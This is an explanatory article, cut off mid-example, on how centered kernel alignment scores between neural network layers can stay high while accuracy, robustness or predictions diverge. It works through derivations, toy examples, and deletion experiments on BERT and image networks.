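# Experiments where centered kernel alignment stays high while network function or behavior diverges

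## What CKA measures and what counts as a change in function

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of two neural network layers on the same inputs and returns a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations differ by no more than a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. Since 2019, researchers have used CKA to test whether networks with different random starting points, training data or designs develop similar internal representations, and neuroscientists have used it to compare networks with brains. Most researchers who use CKA want to learn about behavior, which it doesn't measure directly. Some pairs of networks score close to 1 but differ in accuracy, robustness or their answers to particular inputs, while other pairs give the same answers despite having very different activations.

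### From activations to one number

A network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. For $n$ inputs, the activations of a layer with $p$ units form a matrix with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this matrix the layer's representation. Each row is a point in $p$-dimensional space, so the inputs form a cloud of points. The principal components are directions in that space, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A readout is anything that turns the representation into an output, such as the network's own later layers or a separately trained classifier.

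The units in a layer have an arbitrary order, and two layers may have different numbers of units, so comparing layers unit by unit makes little sense. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA to neural network research in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to avoid this problem. CKA measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each representation, then compares the two patterns of similarity.

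For linear CKA, the usual version, the recipe is short. Subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Call the centered matrices $X$ and $Y$. Form $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, two $n \times n$ matrices whose entries are the inner products between inputs: positive where two inputs move the layer away from its average in similar directions, negative where they move it in opposite ones. Then read $K$ and $L$ as two long lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

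$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Most papers write the formula with a statistic called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, but *SOTAlign* (2026) includes a proof that the result equals this cosine.

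Take four inputs and a layer A with two units, whose activations are (3, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0). The column means are 2 and 1, and centering gives (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The matrix of inner products is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Layer B is the same except that its first unit is twice as strong, so its centered activations are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its matrix $L$ has ±4 in place of ±1 in the top left block. So $\langle K, L\rangle = 16 + 4 = 20$, the two norms are $\sqrt{8}$ and $\sqrt{68}$, and CKA is about 0.86. But B has lost no information, because if the next layer halves the weight on the first unit, the output is the same as before.

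Switching off the second unit of B gives layer C, whose four points are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0), and (0, 0). The third and fourth inputs now map to the same point, so no readout of C can tell them apart. CKA between B and C is $64/(\sqrt{68}\cdot 8)$, or about 0.97. This destructive change lowered the score by only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the harmless change.

### What leaves the score unchanged

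Rotating a representation means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. Since $QQ^\top$ is the identity, $XQ(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$, so the inner products and the CKA score don't change. The same holds for reflections and reorderings of the units, which are also multiplications by orthogonal matrices. Multiplying all activations by one constant scales CKA's numerator and denominator equally, and centering removes any constant added to a unit.

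A general invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others, changes the CKA score, as in the step from A to B. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, though there is a decent argument for a measure that such maps leave unchanged. If a fully connected layer follows, any invertible map $A$ of the activations can be cancelled by putting $A^{-1}$ into the next weights, so the network still computes the same function. Some earlier researchers had wanted an invariant measure for this reason. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation, and so is useless. They also pointed out that training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that networks from different random seeds develop similar large principal components. The theorem is a strong objection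 for wide layers, but the point about training concerns how a network came to be rather than what it computes afterwards. Because CKA lacks this invariance, its score moves under some changes that cannot affect the output.

CKA can also score pairs of inputs with other kernels, such as the RBF kernel, which replaces the inner product with $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. A small $\sigma$ emphasizes close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs and got similar results with the RBF and linear kernels in most experiments. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024) report that the linear kernel has since become nearly universal. They also warn that having few inputs and many units inflates the ordinary score.

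### Two older measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the units in each of two representations, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares, and it stays the same under any invertible linear map of either representation.

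Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Its square is

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first center both matrices and scale them to norm 1, which confines the squared distance to the range from 0 to 2. Done that way, the squared distance is 0.10 between layers A and B and 0.21 between B and C. Procrustes distance puts the destructive change further away than the harmless one, the reverse of the order that CKA gave.

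### How a high score came to mean similar processing

CKA was adopted because it matched corresponding layers across networks far more reliably than CCA did. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted a success when the two layers were in the same position. The success rate was 99.3% for linear CKA, 1.4% and 10.6% for the two CCA averages, between 9.9% and 15.1% for two refinements of CCA, and 45.4% for linear regression of one layer on the other. For the numerator of CKA without its normalization, it was 22.2%.

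This gap is large, but matches were scored by the layers' position in the architecture, and nobody measured whether the matched layers did the same job. The gap was also smaller on Transformers, the design behind today's language models, where all the measures did reasonably well.

The same paper has an early example of a high CKA score being used to draw a conclusion about how a network processes its input. The team repeated the layers of a network eight times and found that more than half of the resulting layers scored as very similar to the last one. They took this to mean that the later layers were not refining the representation. To check, they trained a classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. The classifier results established that the score and function agreed in this case.

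Other papers adopted CKA because of the layer-matching result, which *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) cites as its reason for using the measure. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes linear CKA as a leading choice for analyzing representations. Interpretations of CKA scores also became broader. *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) takes high values as a sign of strong similarity and uses them for insight into how well a model generalizes across kinds of images. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) is more careful. It treats high scores among late layers as evidence of little further refinement, but notes that the scores show similar geometry and not that the layers do nothing.

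Kornblith and colleagues themselves called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on. The problem remains, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) observes that researchers typically report a single measure even though different measures often conflict.

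### What "function" can mean

Comparing CKA with function is difficult partly because experimenters use "function" to mean several different things. The coarsest measure is accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly. A finer measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class. Equally accurate networks can still make different predictions. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every input, or on only 80% of them if they never err on the same input.

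Accuracy under distribution shift, meaning accuracy on inputs of a different kind from the training data, can vary widely between networks that otherwise look alike. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of the language model BERT, which other researchers had fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to expose a reliance on shared words. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that close agreement between two networks may only reflect easy inputs.

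Robustness is how well a network's output survives a small disturbance, and it can differ depending on whether the inputs or the weights are disturbed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. With random noise on the inputs, the expected extra error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so it is the same for two networks with the same product. With noise on the weights, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the readout weights taken separately, so two networks can compute an identical function but differ in their robustness to weight noise. The paper reports a similar result in nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits. Versions padded with redundant units gave exactly the same outputs as the originals, but their test error rose faster under weight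 noise.

Lastly, function can mean the information a readout can extract from a representation. Experimenters often test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation. Under the strict definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), two representations are functionally similar for a task when neither holds any information about the correct answer that the other lacks. The two networks' outputs may still differ, because their later layers may use the information differently. This meaning is the most directly relevant to a CKA score because it concerns the representation alone, whereas accuracy, agreement and robustness also depend on the later layers.

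### Two ways for score and function to part

Ding and colleagues borrowed two terms from statistical testing. A similarity measure should have sensitivity, meaning it responds to changes that affect function, and specificity, meaning it does not respond to changes that leave function intact. A high score between networks with different function is a failure of sensitivity, which undermines any argument that two networks work alike because their score is high. A low score between networks with the same function is a failure of specificity, which undermines any argument that two networks work differently because their score is low.

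CKA's simplest failure of sensitivity occurs when you copy a network and retrain only the layers after the one being compared. The representation at that layer stays identical, so CKA is exactly 1 whatever outputs the retrained layers produce. Braun and colleagues point out that function can change entirely downstream in this way. A CKA score at one layer can at most reflect what that layer makes available to later ones.

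Braun and colleagues also demonstrate the opposite failure, in which representations change but function does not. Multiplying $W_1$ in a linear network by any invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Using this freedom and others, they found weights that perfectly solve a task about items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. The inner products between the items then bear no relation to the hierarchy. In a nonlinear network for handwritten digits, they reshaped the activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted class on the training set fixed. They did not compute CKA, but CKA compares centered versions of the same inner-product matrices, so it is open to the same manipulation.

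Almudévar and Ortega prove that if each of two representations can be mapped onto the other without loss, the two are functionally similar for every task whose answers are determined by the input. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, the probability that one representation could replace the other and keep at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as their score for mutual reconstruction approached 1. High functional similarity was also common at low reconstruction scores, so a low score does not rule it out. CKA tracked the reconstruction score closely ($R^2 = 0.937$), though they tested this only on fully connected networks. The guarantee extends to CKA only as far as CKA tracks the reconstruction score. For layers B and C above, the reconstruction score is 0.8 and CKA is 0.97.

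## The algebra: how the score stays near 1 when the function changes

Going from layer B to layer C permanently merged two inputs but lowered CKA by only 0.03. Rewriting the score in terms of principal components explains why the drop was so small.

### How much each component counts

The matrix $K = XX^\top$ is a sum with one term per principal component:

$$K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^\top$$

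Each entry of the vector $u_i$ is one input's position along component $i$, with the whole vector rescaled to length 1. The number $\lambda_i$ is $n$ times the variance along that component. The factor $n$ cancels in everything below, so $\lambda_i$ can stand for the variance. The second representation has the same form, $L = \sum_j \mu_j\, v_j v_j^\top$.

The inner product of $u_iu_i^\top$ and $v_jv_j^\top$ is $(u_i^\top v_j)^2$, the squared cosine between two patterns across the inputs. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, so $\|K\|_F^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and likewise for $L$. Putting these into the definition gives the spectral form of linear CKA, which appears in the original paper by Kornblith and colleagues:

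$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Each pair of components, one from each network, adds its squared cosine times the product of its two variances to the numerator. If two networks share a component of variance 10 and another of variance 1, the first adds 100 and the second adds 1. CCA's average of squared correlations is, up to a constant, the same sum over pairs without the variances, so the two measures differ only in this weighting.

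When one component holds nearly all the variance in both representations, the double sum reduces to a single term, $(u_1^\top v_1)^2$. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) used this to interpret a pattern in large image networks, where long runs of consecutive layers score close to 1 against one another even though every layer applies a nonlinear transformation to its input. The layers in such a run share a dominant first component, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* had already reported that removing it nearly erases the pattern. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reported something similar in LLaMA-2 chat models, where the first component hardly changes from one layer to the next and the top three largely determine the CKA between neighboring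 layers.

### What deletion costs

Suppose $Y$ is a copy of $X$ that keeps only the top $k$ components. The surviving components match exactly, so the numerator is the sum of their squared variances. The denominator contains the square root of that same sum and the square root of the sum over all components. Dividing leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, X_{\text{top }k}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i}\lambda_i^2}}$$

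The step from B to C deleted a component in this way. Layer B has components of variance 8 and 2 (counting the factor $n$), and keeping only the first gives a CKA of $\sqrt{64/68}$, or 0.97.

Suppose a representation has one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1, so the small components together hold half of the total variance. Deleting all hundred reduces the representation from 101 dimensions to one, yet the CKA between the original and the reduced version is still $\sqrt{10{,}000/10{,}100}$, or about 0.995.

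How much the deletion changes function depends on which components the readout uses. Suppose the components are statistically independent and the correct label is the sign of each input's position along one of the small ones. Before that component is deleted, a linear readout can get every label right by putting all its weight on it. Afterwards, no readout can do better than chance. A CKA of 0.995 therefore guarantees nothing about an arbitrary readout, and any bound on readouts derived from high CKA has to restrict which readouts or labels it covers.

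Procrustes distance weights the components less steeply. With the same centering and scaling as before, the squared distance equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that this cosine equals normalized Bures similarity, which other researchers had proposed separately for comparing matrices like $K$ and $L$. For the top $k$ components it equals $\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i / \sum_i \lambda_i}$, which uses the variances where CKA uses their squares. In the example it falls to $\sqrt{100/200}$, or 0.707.

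Components can also go wrong without disappearing. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when random noise of equal variance replaces one component. With many inputs, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with everything else, so the component simply drops out of the numerator while the denominator stays as it was. CKA loses that component's share of the squared variances, and the Procrustes cosine loses its share of the plain variances. Both predictions closely matched the scores that they computed on recordings from five monkey experiments. For the representation with variances of 100 and 1, the formulas give:

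| Change to the representation | CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hundred small components | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| Delete the one large component | 0.100 | 0.707 |
| Replace one small component with noise | 0.9999 | 0.995 |
| Replace all hundred with noise | 0.990 | about 0.5 |

The two deletions remove equal amounts of variance and give the same Procrustes distance, but their CKA scores are at opposite ends of the range. If the readout uses only the small components, deleting the large one lowers CKA to 0.100 without changing any predictions.

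Procrustes distance is not always a stricter measure than CKA. On one of the monkey datasets, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse, and they limit the finding to that dataset. If a representation has ten thousand components of variance 1 and gains one of variance 1,000, the Procrustes cosine between the old and new representations is 0.95, while CKA is 0.10. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds linking the two measures, but these loosen as the number of dimensions grows.

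There are reasons to give large components more weight, as CKA does. They are similar across random seeds, and Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on large components, have proved useful in other tasks. When they compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the part of the representation that the networks shared lay mainly in the largest components. In the layer just before the output, this shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. If training has put everything the readout needs into those ten dimensions, CKA can ignore the rest without missing anything the readout uses. But CKA is computed without testing whether the large components contain everything the readout needs. They did not in the BERT representations of Ding and colleagues, where deleting small components cut a probe's accuracy well before CKA fell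 noticeably.

Variance ratios in language models go well beyond the hundred to one in the example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models and found between 70% and 99.9%, compared with 50% in the example. The cause is a handful of units that take enormous values at certain token positions. The paper did not compute CKA, but the deletion formula gives a lower bound. If the first component holds a share $w$ of the variance, then keeping it and deleting everything else gives a CKA of at least $w/\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$, however the remaining variance is distributed. This bound is 0.92 at a 70% share and 0.9995 at GPT-2's 97%.

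Activations can have substantial structure outside the first component. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. It captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component. Captured variance weights components by their variance, and CKA squares those weights. The first component's dominance is sometimes easy to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B the extreme values sit mainly at the first token of each text, and leaving that token out cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. So a CKA score between language models can depend heavily on whether the experimenter included the first token.

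### One input among ten thousand

Two networks can also process nearly every input alike and differ completely on a few. How far CKA falls in that case follows from another way of writing it, which Harvey and colleagues give:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{K}{\|K\|_F} - \frac{L}{\|L\|_F}\right\|_F^2$$

Suppose the representations of the $n$ inputs are centered, have length 1, and spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, with $d$ much smaller than $n$. Each dimension then has $\lambda_i = n/d$, so $\|K\|_F^2 = d\,(n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. If we rotate one input's representation by 90 degrees, only that input's row and column of $K$ change.

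The squared entries in the old row add up to about $n/d$, and so do those in the new row. Because the cloud of points is even and the two directions are at right angles, the rows are almost uncorrelated, so the squared difference between them is about $2n/d$. Counting the column as well makes it $4n/d$. The norm of the whole matrix barely moves, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4n/d}{n^2/d} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}$$

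The number of dimensions cancels. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs, completely changing how the network represents one of them lowers CKA by 0.0002. If the new direction lies outside the $d$ dimensions that the other inputs occupy, the new row is zero except for its diagonal entry, and the loss is about $1/n$. Re-centering after the change adds only a smaller-order correction.

The same reasoning covers larger groups of inputs. If the representations of a fraction $f$ of the inputs turn to new directions independently of one another, CKA is roughly $(1-f)^2$. Scrambling 1% of them leaves CKA at 0.98, which most researchers would read as nearly identical. CKA between a classifier that fails on one rare kind of image and one that doesn't could be well above 0.98.

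Scoring each input separately would avoid this problem. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) proposes a score that compares an input's position relative to all the others in two representations. A similar score is the cosine between an input's row in $K$ and its row in $L$. With 10,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, this cosine is about 0.01 for the changed input, while the cosine between the full matrices is 0.9998.

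The $2/n$ result depends heavily on the assumption that all inputs are about equally far from the average. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is an input's squared length, and CKA squares it again, so an input 100 times as long as the others has a squared diagonal entry $100^4$ times as large as theirs. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, if one input is 100 times as long as the others in both networks, its diagonal entry supplies about 97% of the squared norm of each matrix. CKA is then about 0.97 even if the networks represent the other 9,999 inputs in unrelated ways. A theorem about moving a whole subset of inputs away from the rest relies on the same effect.

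Real networks contain such inputs. In the layers with the runs of high scores, Nguyen and colleagues found a few hundred images whose position along the first component was orders of magnitude beyond the median, and these images determined the score. They were distinguished by their background color, which was blue in one network and white in a second network that differed only in its random seed. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images eliminated the runs in all three copies they examined of a 164-layer network, and in one copy leaving out 1% was enough.

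### A score of exactly 1 with different outputs

In the cases so far, the function has changed a lot while the representations have changed only slightly. Two representations can also have a CKA of exactly 1 while the outputs have nothing in common.

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. We can copy a trained classifier and move each class's logit to another class's position. With three classes, for example, the cat logit moves to the dog position, dog to horse, and horse to cat. Reordering units doesn't change CKA, so CKA between the two sets of logits is exactly 1. It is also 1 at every earlier layer, since those layers are identical. But the copy predicts a dog whenever the original predicts a cat, and likewise for the other classes, so their agreement rate is zero, barring ties. If the original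 is right on 90% of inputs, the copy is wrong on all of those and can be right on at most the other 10%.

Switching to Procrustes distance doesn't help, because the distance between the two sets of logits is also zero. Any score that ignores rotations and reflections also ignores permutations. A score for hidden layers has to ignore permutations because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, but the order of the logits matters because it determines which class each one represents.

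The two networks contain exactly the same information, and relabeling the copy's outputs would repair it. If function means the information a network contains, the two have the same function, and a new probe trained on either set of logits would do equally well. CKA fails to detect a change in function here only if function means predictions, which is how most people who deploy a classifier understand it.

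The same thing can happen one layer earlier, when two networks share a hidden representation $H$ and only their readouts differ. CKA at $H$ is then 1, as it was for the copy with retrained later layers. How much the outputs of linear readouts can differ depends on the rank of $H$. If the rank equals the number of inputs, which requires at least as many units as inputs, a linear readout can produce any outputs on those inputs. With fewer units it has less freedom, but it can still reverse every two-class decision by flipping the signs of its weights and bias. A sufficiently large nonlinear readout can produce any outputs as long as no two inputs share a representation.

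### When function does pin down the representation

If function and representation can come apart this easily, it needs explaining that CKA ever gives sensible results, such as matching the corresponding layers of independently trained networks. Braun and colleagues offer a partial answer for two-layer linear networks, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, by describing every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. They assume that the hidden layer is no narrower than the smaller of the input and output layers, and nothing about the training data or the learning algorithm. Writing $H$ for the hidden activations on the training inputs, they distinguish four classes of solution:

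| Class | Pairs of weights it contains | Inner products among inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | All pairs with the lowest training error | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Those with the smallest $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Those with the smallest $\|H\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Those with the smallest $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |

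The freedom in the first two classes has two sources. One is the invertible matrix that cancels between $W_1$ and $W_2$, which changes the inner products between hidden activations unless it is a rotation or reflection. The other is input directions that are irrelevant to the task, which the network may pass into the hidden layer as long as $W_2$ cancels them. Restricting the norm of $W_2W_1$ limits neither source, because neither affects this product.

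Restricting the norms of the separate pieces rules out both stretches and irrelevant directions, because any stretch that shrinks one piece enlarges the other, and irrelevant directions add to the norm without reducing the error. Only rotations and reflections remain, and these don't change inner products. Minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions generally have different inner-product matrices. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm matrix reflected only the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm matrix mixed it with the similarities among the inputs. The two classes of solutions coincide when the inputs have equal variance in all directions and no correlations.

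The classes also explain why robustness to input noise and robustness to weight noise affect the representation so differently. The extra error from input noise is proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, which the least-squares solutions minimize while leaving the inner products almost free. Similarly, the lowest error that a trained solution can reach on a second dataset depends only on $W_2W_1$, so the hidden activations on the training inputs give no information about it. Weight noise affects each layer separately, since noise in $W_2$ multiplies the hidden activations and noise in $W_1$ passes through $W_2$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a term proportional to $\|H\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm class.

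One hidden unit and one training input are enough to show the effect. Let the target be 1, so that the activation times the readout weight must equal 1. An activation of 10 with a weight of 0.1 gives the right answer, and so does an activation of 1 with a weight of 1. Input noise affects the two networks equally, but weight noise adds error in the ratio of $100 + 0.01$ to $1 + 1$, or about fifty times as much for the first network. Only activations of 1 and −1 minimize the error from weight noise, and they are reflections of each other.

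Nonlinear networks are too complicated for a full list of solutions, so Braun and colleagues used demonstrations instead. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs) to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They started from small weights, which encourages representations that follow the task. The elephant picture came from one of these networks, though the method for producing it could change the network's exact outputs.

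Stricter edits preserved every output exactly on the inputs concerned. One scaled up a unit's incoming weights and scaled down its outgoing weights by the same factor. Others inserted units with random incoming weights and no outgoing effect, duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights, or added weights along input directions that never vary in the training data. These edits changed the representation so much that the digit classes no longer showed in the matrix of inner products.

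The noise tests on eight such networks broadly followed the linear theory. Input noise hurt only the networks with extra weights along the unused input directions. Weight noise hurt the rescaled and padded networks more than the originals, but not the networks with extra input weights. Duplicated units were less affected by noise than the other additions, because averaging over copies cancels some of it. With almost no noise, none of the edits affected test error.

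These experiments used three measures other than CKA: uncentered inner products, correlations between distance matrices, and linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's. In the linear simulations, predictivity depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks in the free classes had activations that filled more dimensions, so they predicted other networks well, even those that computed a different function. Predictivity was lowest when a network in a restricted class was used to predict one in a free class, even when both computed the same function. These results aren't direct evidence about CKA, which isn't a regression.

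The results about inner products carry over to CKA, because CKA depends only on inner products. Two networks in the same restricted class, trained on the same task, have identical inner products on the training inputs, so their hidden layers have a CKA of exactly 1. In the free classes, CKA can change a lot while the function stays the same. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates how far CKA falls when noise irrelevant to the task is added. If the original representation has $k$ dimensions and strong noise spreads over many new ones, CKA with the original falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 inputs that is 0.1, and a readout that ignores the new units gives the same outputs as before.

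Ordinary training probably leaves most of this freedom unused. Braun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent and common forms of regularization favor solutions with small norms, which would explain why independently trained networks often look alike. If they are right, a high CKA between two trained networks partly reflects a shared preference for small weights, in addition to any similarity in their functions. The theory covers only two-layer linear networks at their lowest training error, so this is a conjecture for deep networks.

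In the minimum representation-norm class, the matrix of inner products between the hidden representations of the training inputs is the matrix square root of $\hat Y\hat Y^\top$, where $\hat Y$ holds the network's outputs with one row per training input. Permuting the class labels in the training targets permutes the columns of $\hat Y$ and leaves $\hat Y\hat Y^\top$ unchanged. Two networks can therefore both be as robust to weight noise as possible, have a hidden-layer CKA of 1, and still predict different classes for every training input.

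## Deleting parts of a representation and testing whether the score notices

The deletion formula gives the CKA between a representation and a copy with some components removed, but it takes an experiment to show whether a readout needed those components. In 2021, Ding and colleagues deleted components from a BERT layer step by step, measuring how well a probe still worked and how much several similarity measures changed. They then turned the idea into a general test of similarity measures, and later researchers have run related tests on many more measures and networks.

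### The deletion test on BERT

Ding and colleagues used copies of BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 units, that had been pretrained on general text but not fine-tuned for a particular task. They removed a layer's principal components, starting from the smallest, and at each stage measured the accuracy of a linear probe on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Each trimmed representation has fewer columns, so it needs its own probe. A fall in accuracy therefore means that the layer has lost information about sentiment, not just that an old probe no longer fits.

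With the last layer intact, the probe classified 80% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Because any deletion produces a distance above zero, the team called a distance detectable only if it exceeded the average distance between networks pretrained from different random seeds. Besides CKA and Procrustes distance, they tested projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which averages the CCA correlations but gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations.

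| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

CKA rated the damaged layer as more similar to the original than the same layer of an intact network with another seed until almost 745 of the 768 components had been deleted. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is a clear failure of sensitivity, and the formula predicts it because the deletions began with the smallest components.

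### What the seed baseline does to the verdict

The 97% figure depends on the baseline similarity between seeds as well as on the deletions. In the earlier example, a representation has one component of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1. If CKA between two seeds is 0.9, a deletion pushes CKA below that baseline only when the deleted components hold more than 19% of the squared variance. All hundred small components together hold 1%, so deleting every one of them would go undetected. If CKA between seeds were 0.999, deleting about 20 of them would be enough to detect. With Procrustes distance and a cosine of 0.9 between seeds, the test would detect the deletion of more than 38 small components.

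So a measure can cross its threshold late either because deletions barely change it or because it places networks with different seeds far apart. A separate experiment by Ding and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. They took five pairs of pretrained BERT networks that differed only in their seed, and compared every layer of one network in each pair with every layer of both.

Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, which is a failure of specificity if the two layers do much the same job. Random seeds probably add noise mostly to the small components, which the CCA measures weight heavily. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other network than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Under Procrustes distance, this held only for layers four or five apart.

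CKA's distance between seeds was therefore fairly small compared with its distances between layers, while PWCCA's was large. Yet PWCCA crossed its threshold first and CKA crossed last. This suggests that CKA crossed late because deletions barely changed it, rather than because its threshold was unusually high. The layer 7 comparison doesn't establish this for the last layer, though, where seeds may differ more.

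I think the distance between seeds is a sensible threshold for this experiment, if a sensible threshold is one based on a nearly harmless difference. Probe accuracy varied only a little from one pretraining seed to another, so a deletion that lowers it by 17 points should produce a larger distance than a change of seed. But other networks that differ only in their seed behave very differently on unusual inputs, and a measure that separates those networks is detecting a real difference. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that their initial intuition about seeds needed refinement, and their general test does not rely on it.

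### From a threshold to a correlation

The general test replaces the threshold with a ranking. It needs a similarity measure, which supplies a distance $d$, and a measure of function $f$, such as probe accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, layer or number of deleted components.
2. Choose one as the reference $A$, normally the one with the highest accuracy.
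3. For every other representation $B$, compute the distance $d(A,B)$ and the difference in function $|f(A) - f(B)|$.
4. Rank the representations by distance and again by difference in function, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The reference should be an accurate network because accurate networks tend to resemble one another. An inaccurate reference may be far from accurate networks and even further from inaccurate ones that make different mistakes, so distance from it would be a poor measure of accuracy.

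A small invented example shows how the correlation penalizes a measure. Suppose that four altered versions of a network compare with the reference like this:

| Version | Loss of accuracy (points) | CKA distance (1 − CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 1 | 0.10 |
| Small deletion | 3 | 0.02 |
| Larger deletion | 8 | 0.04 |
| Nearly everything deleted | 15 | 0.30 |

By loss of accuracy the versions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and by distance they rank 3, 1, 2, 4. Spearman's rank correlation is

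$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

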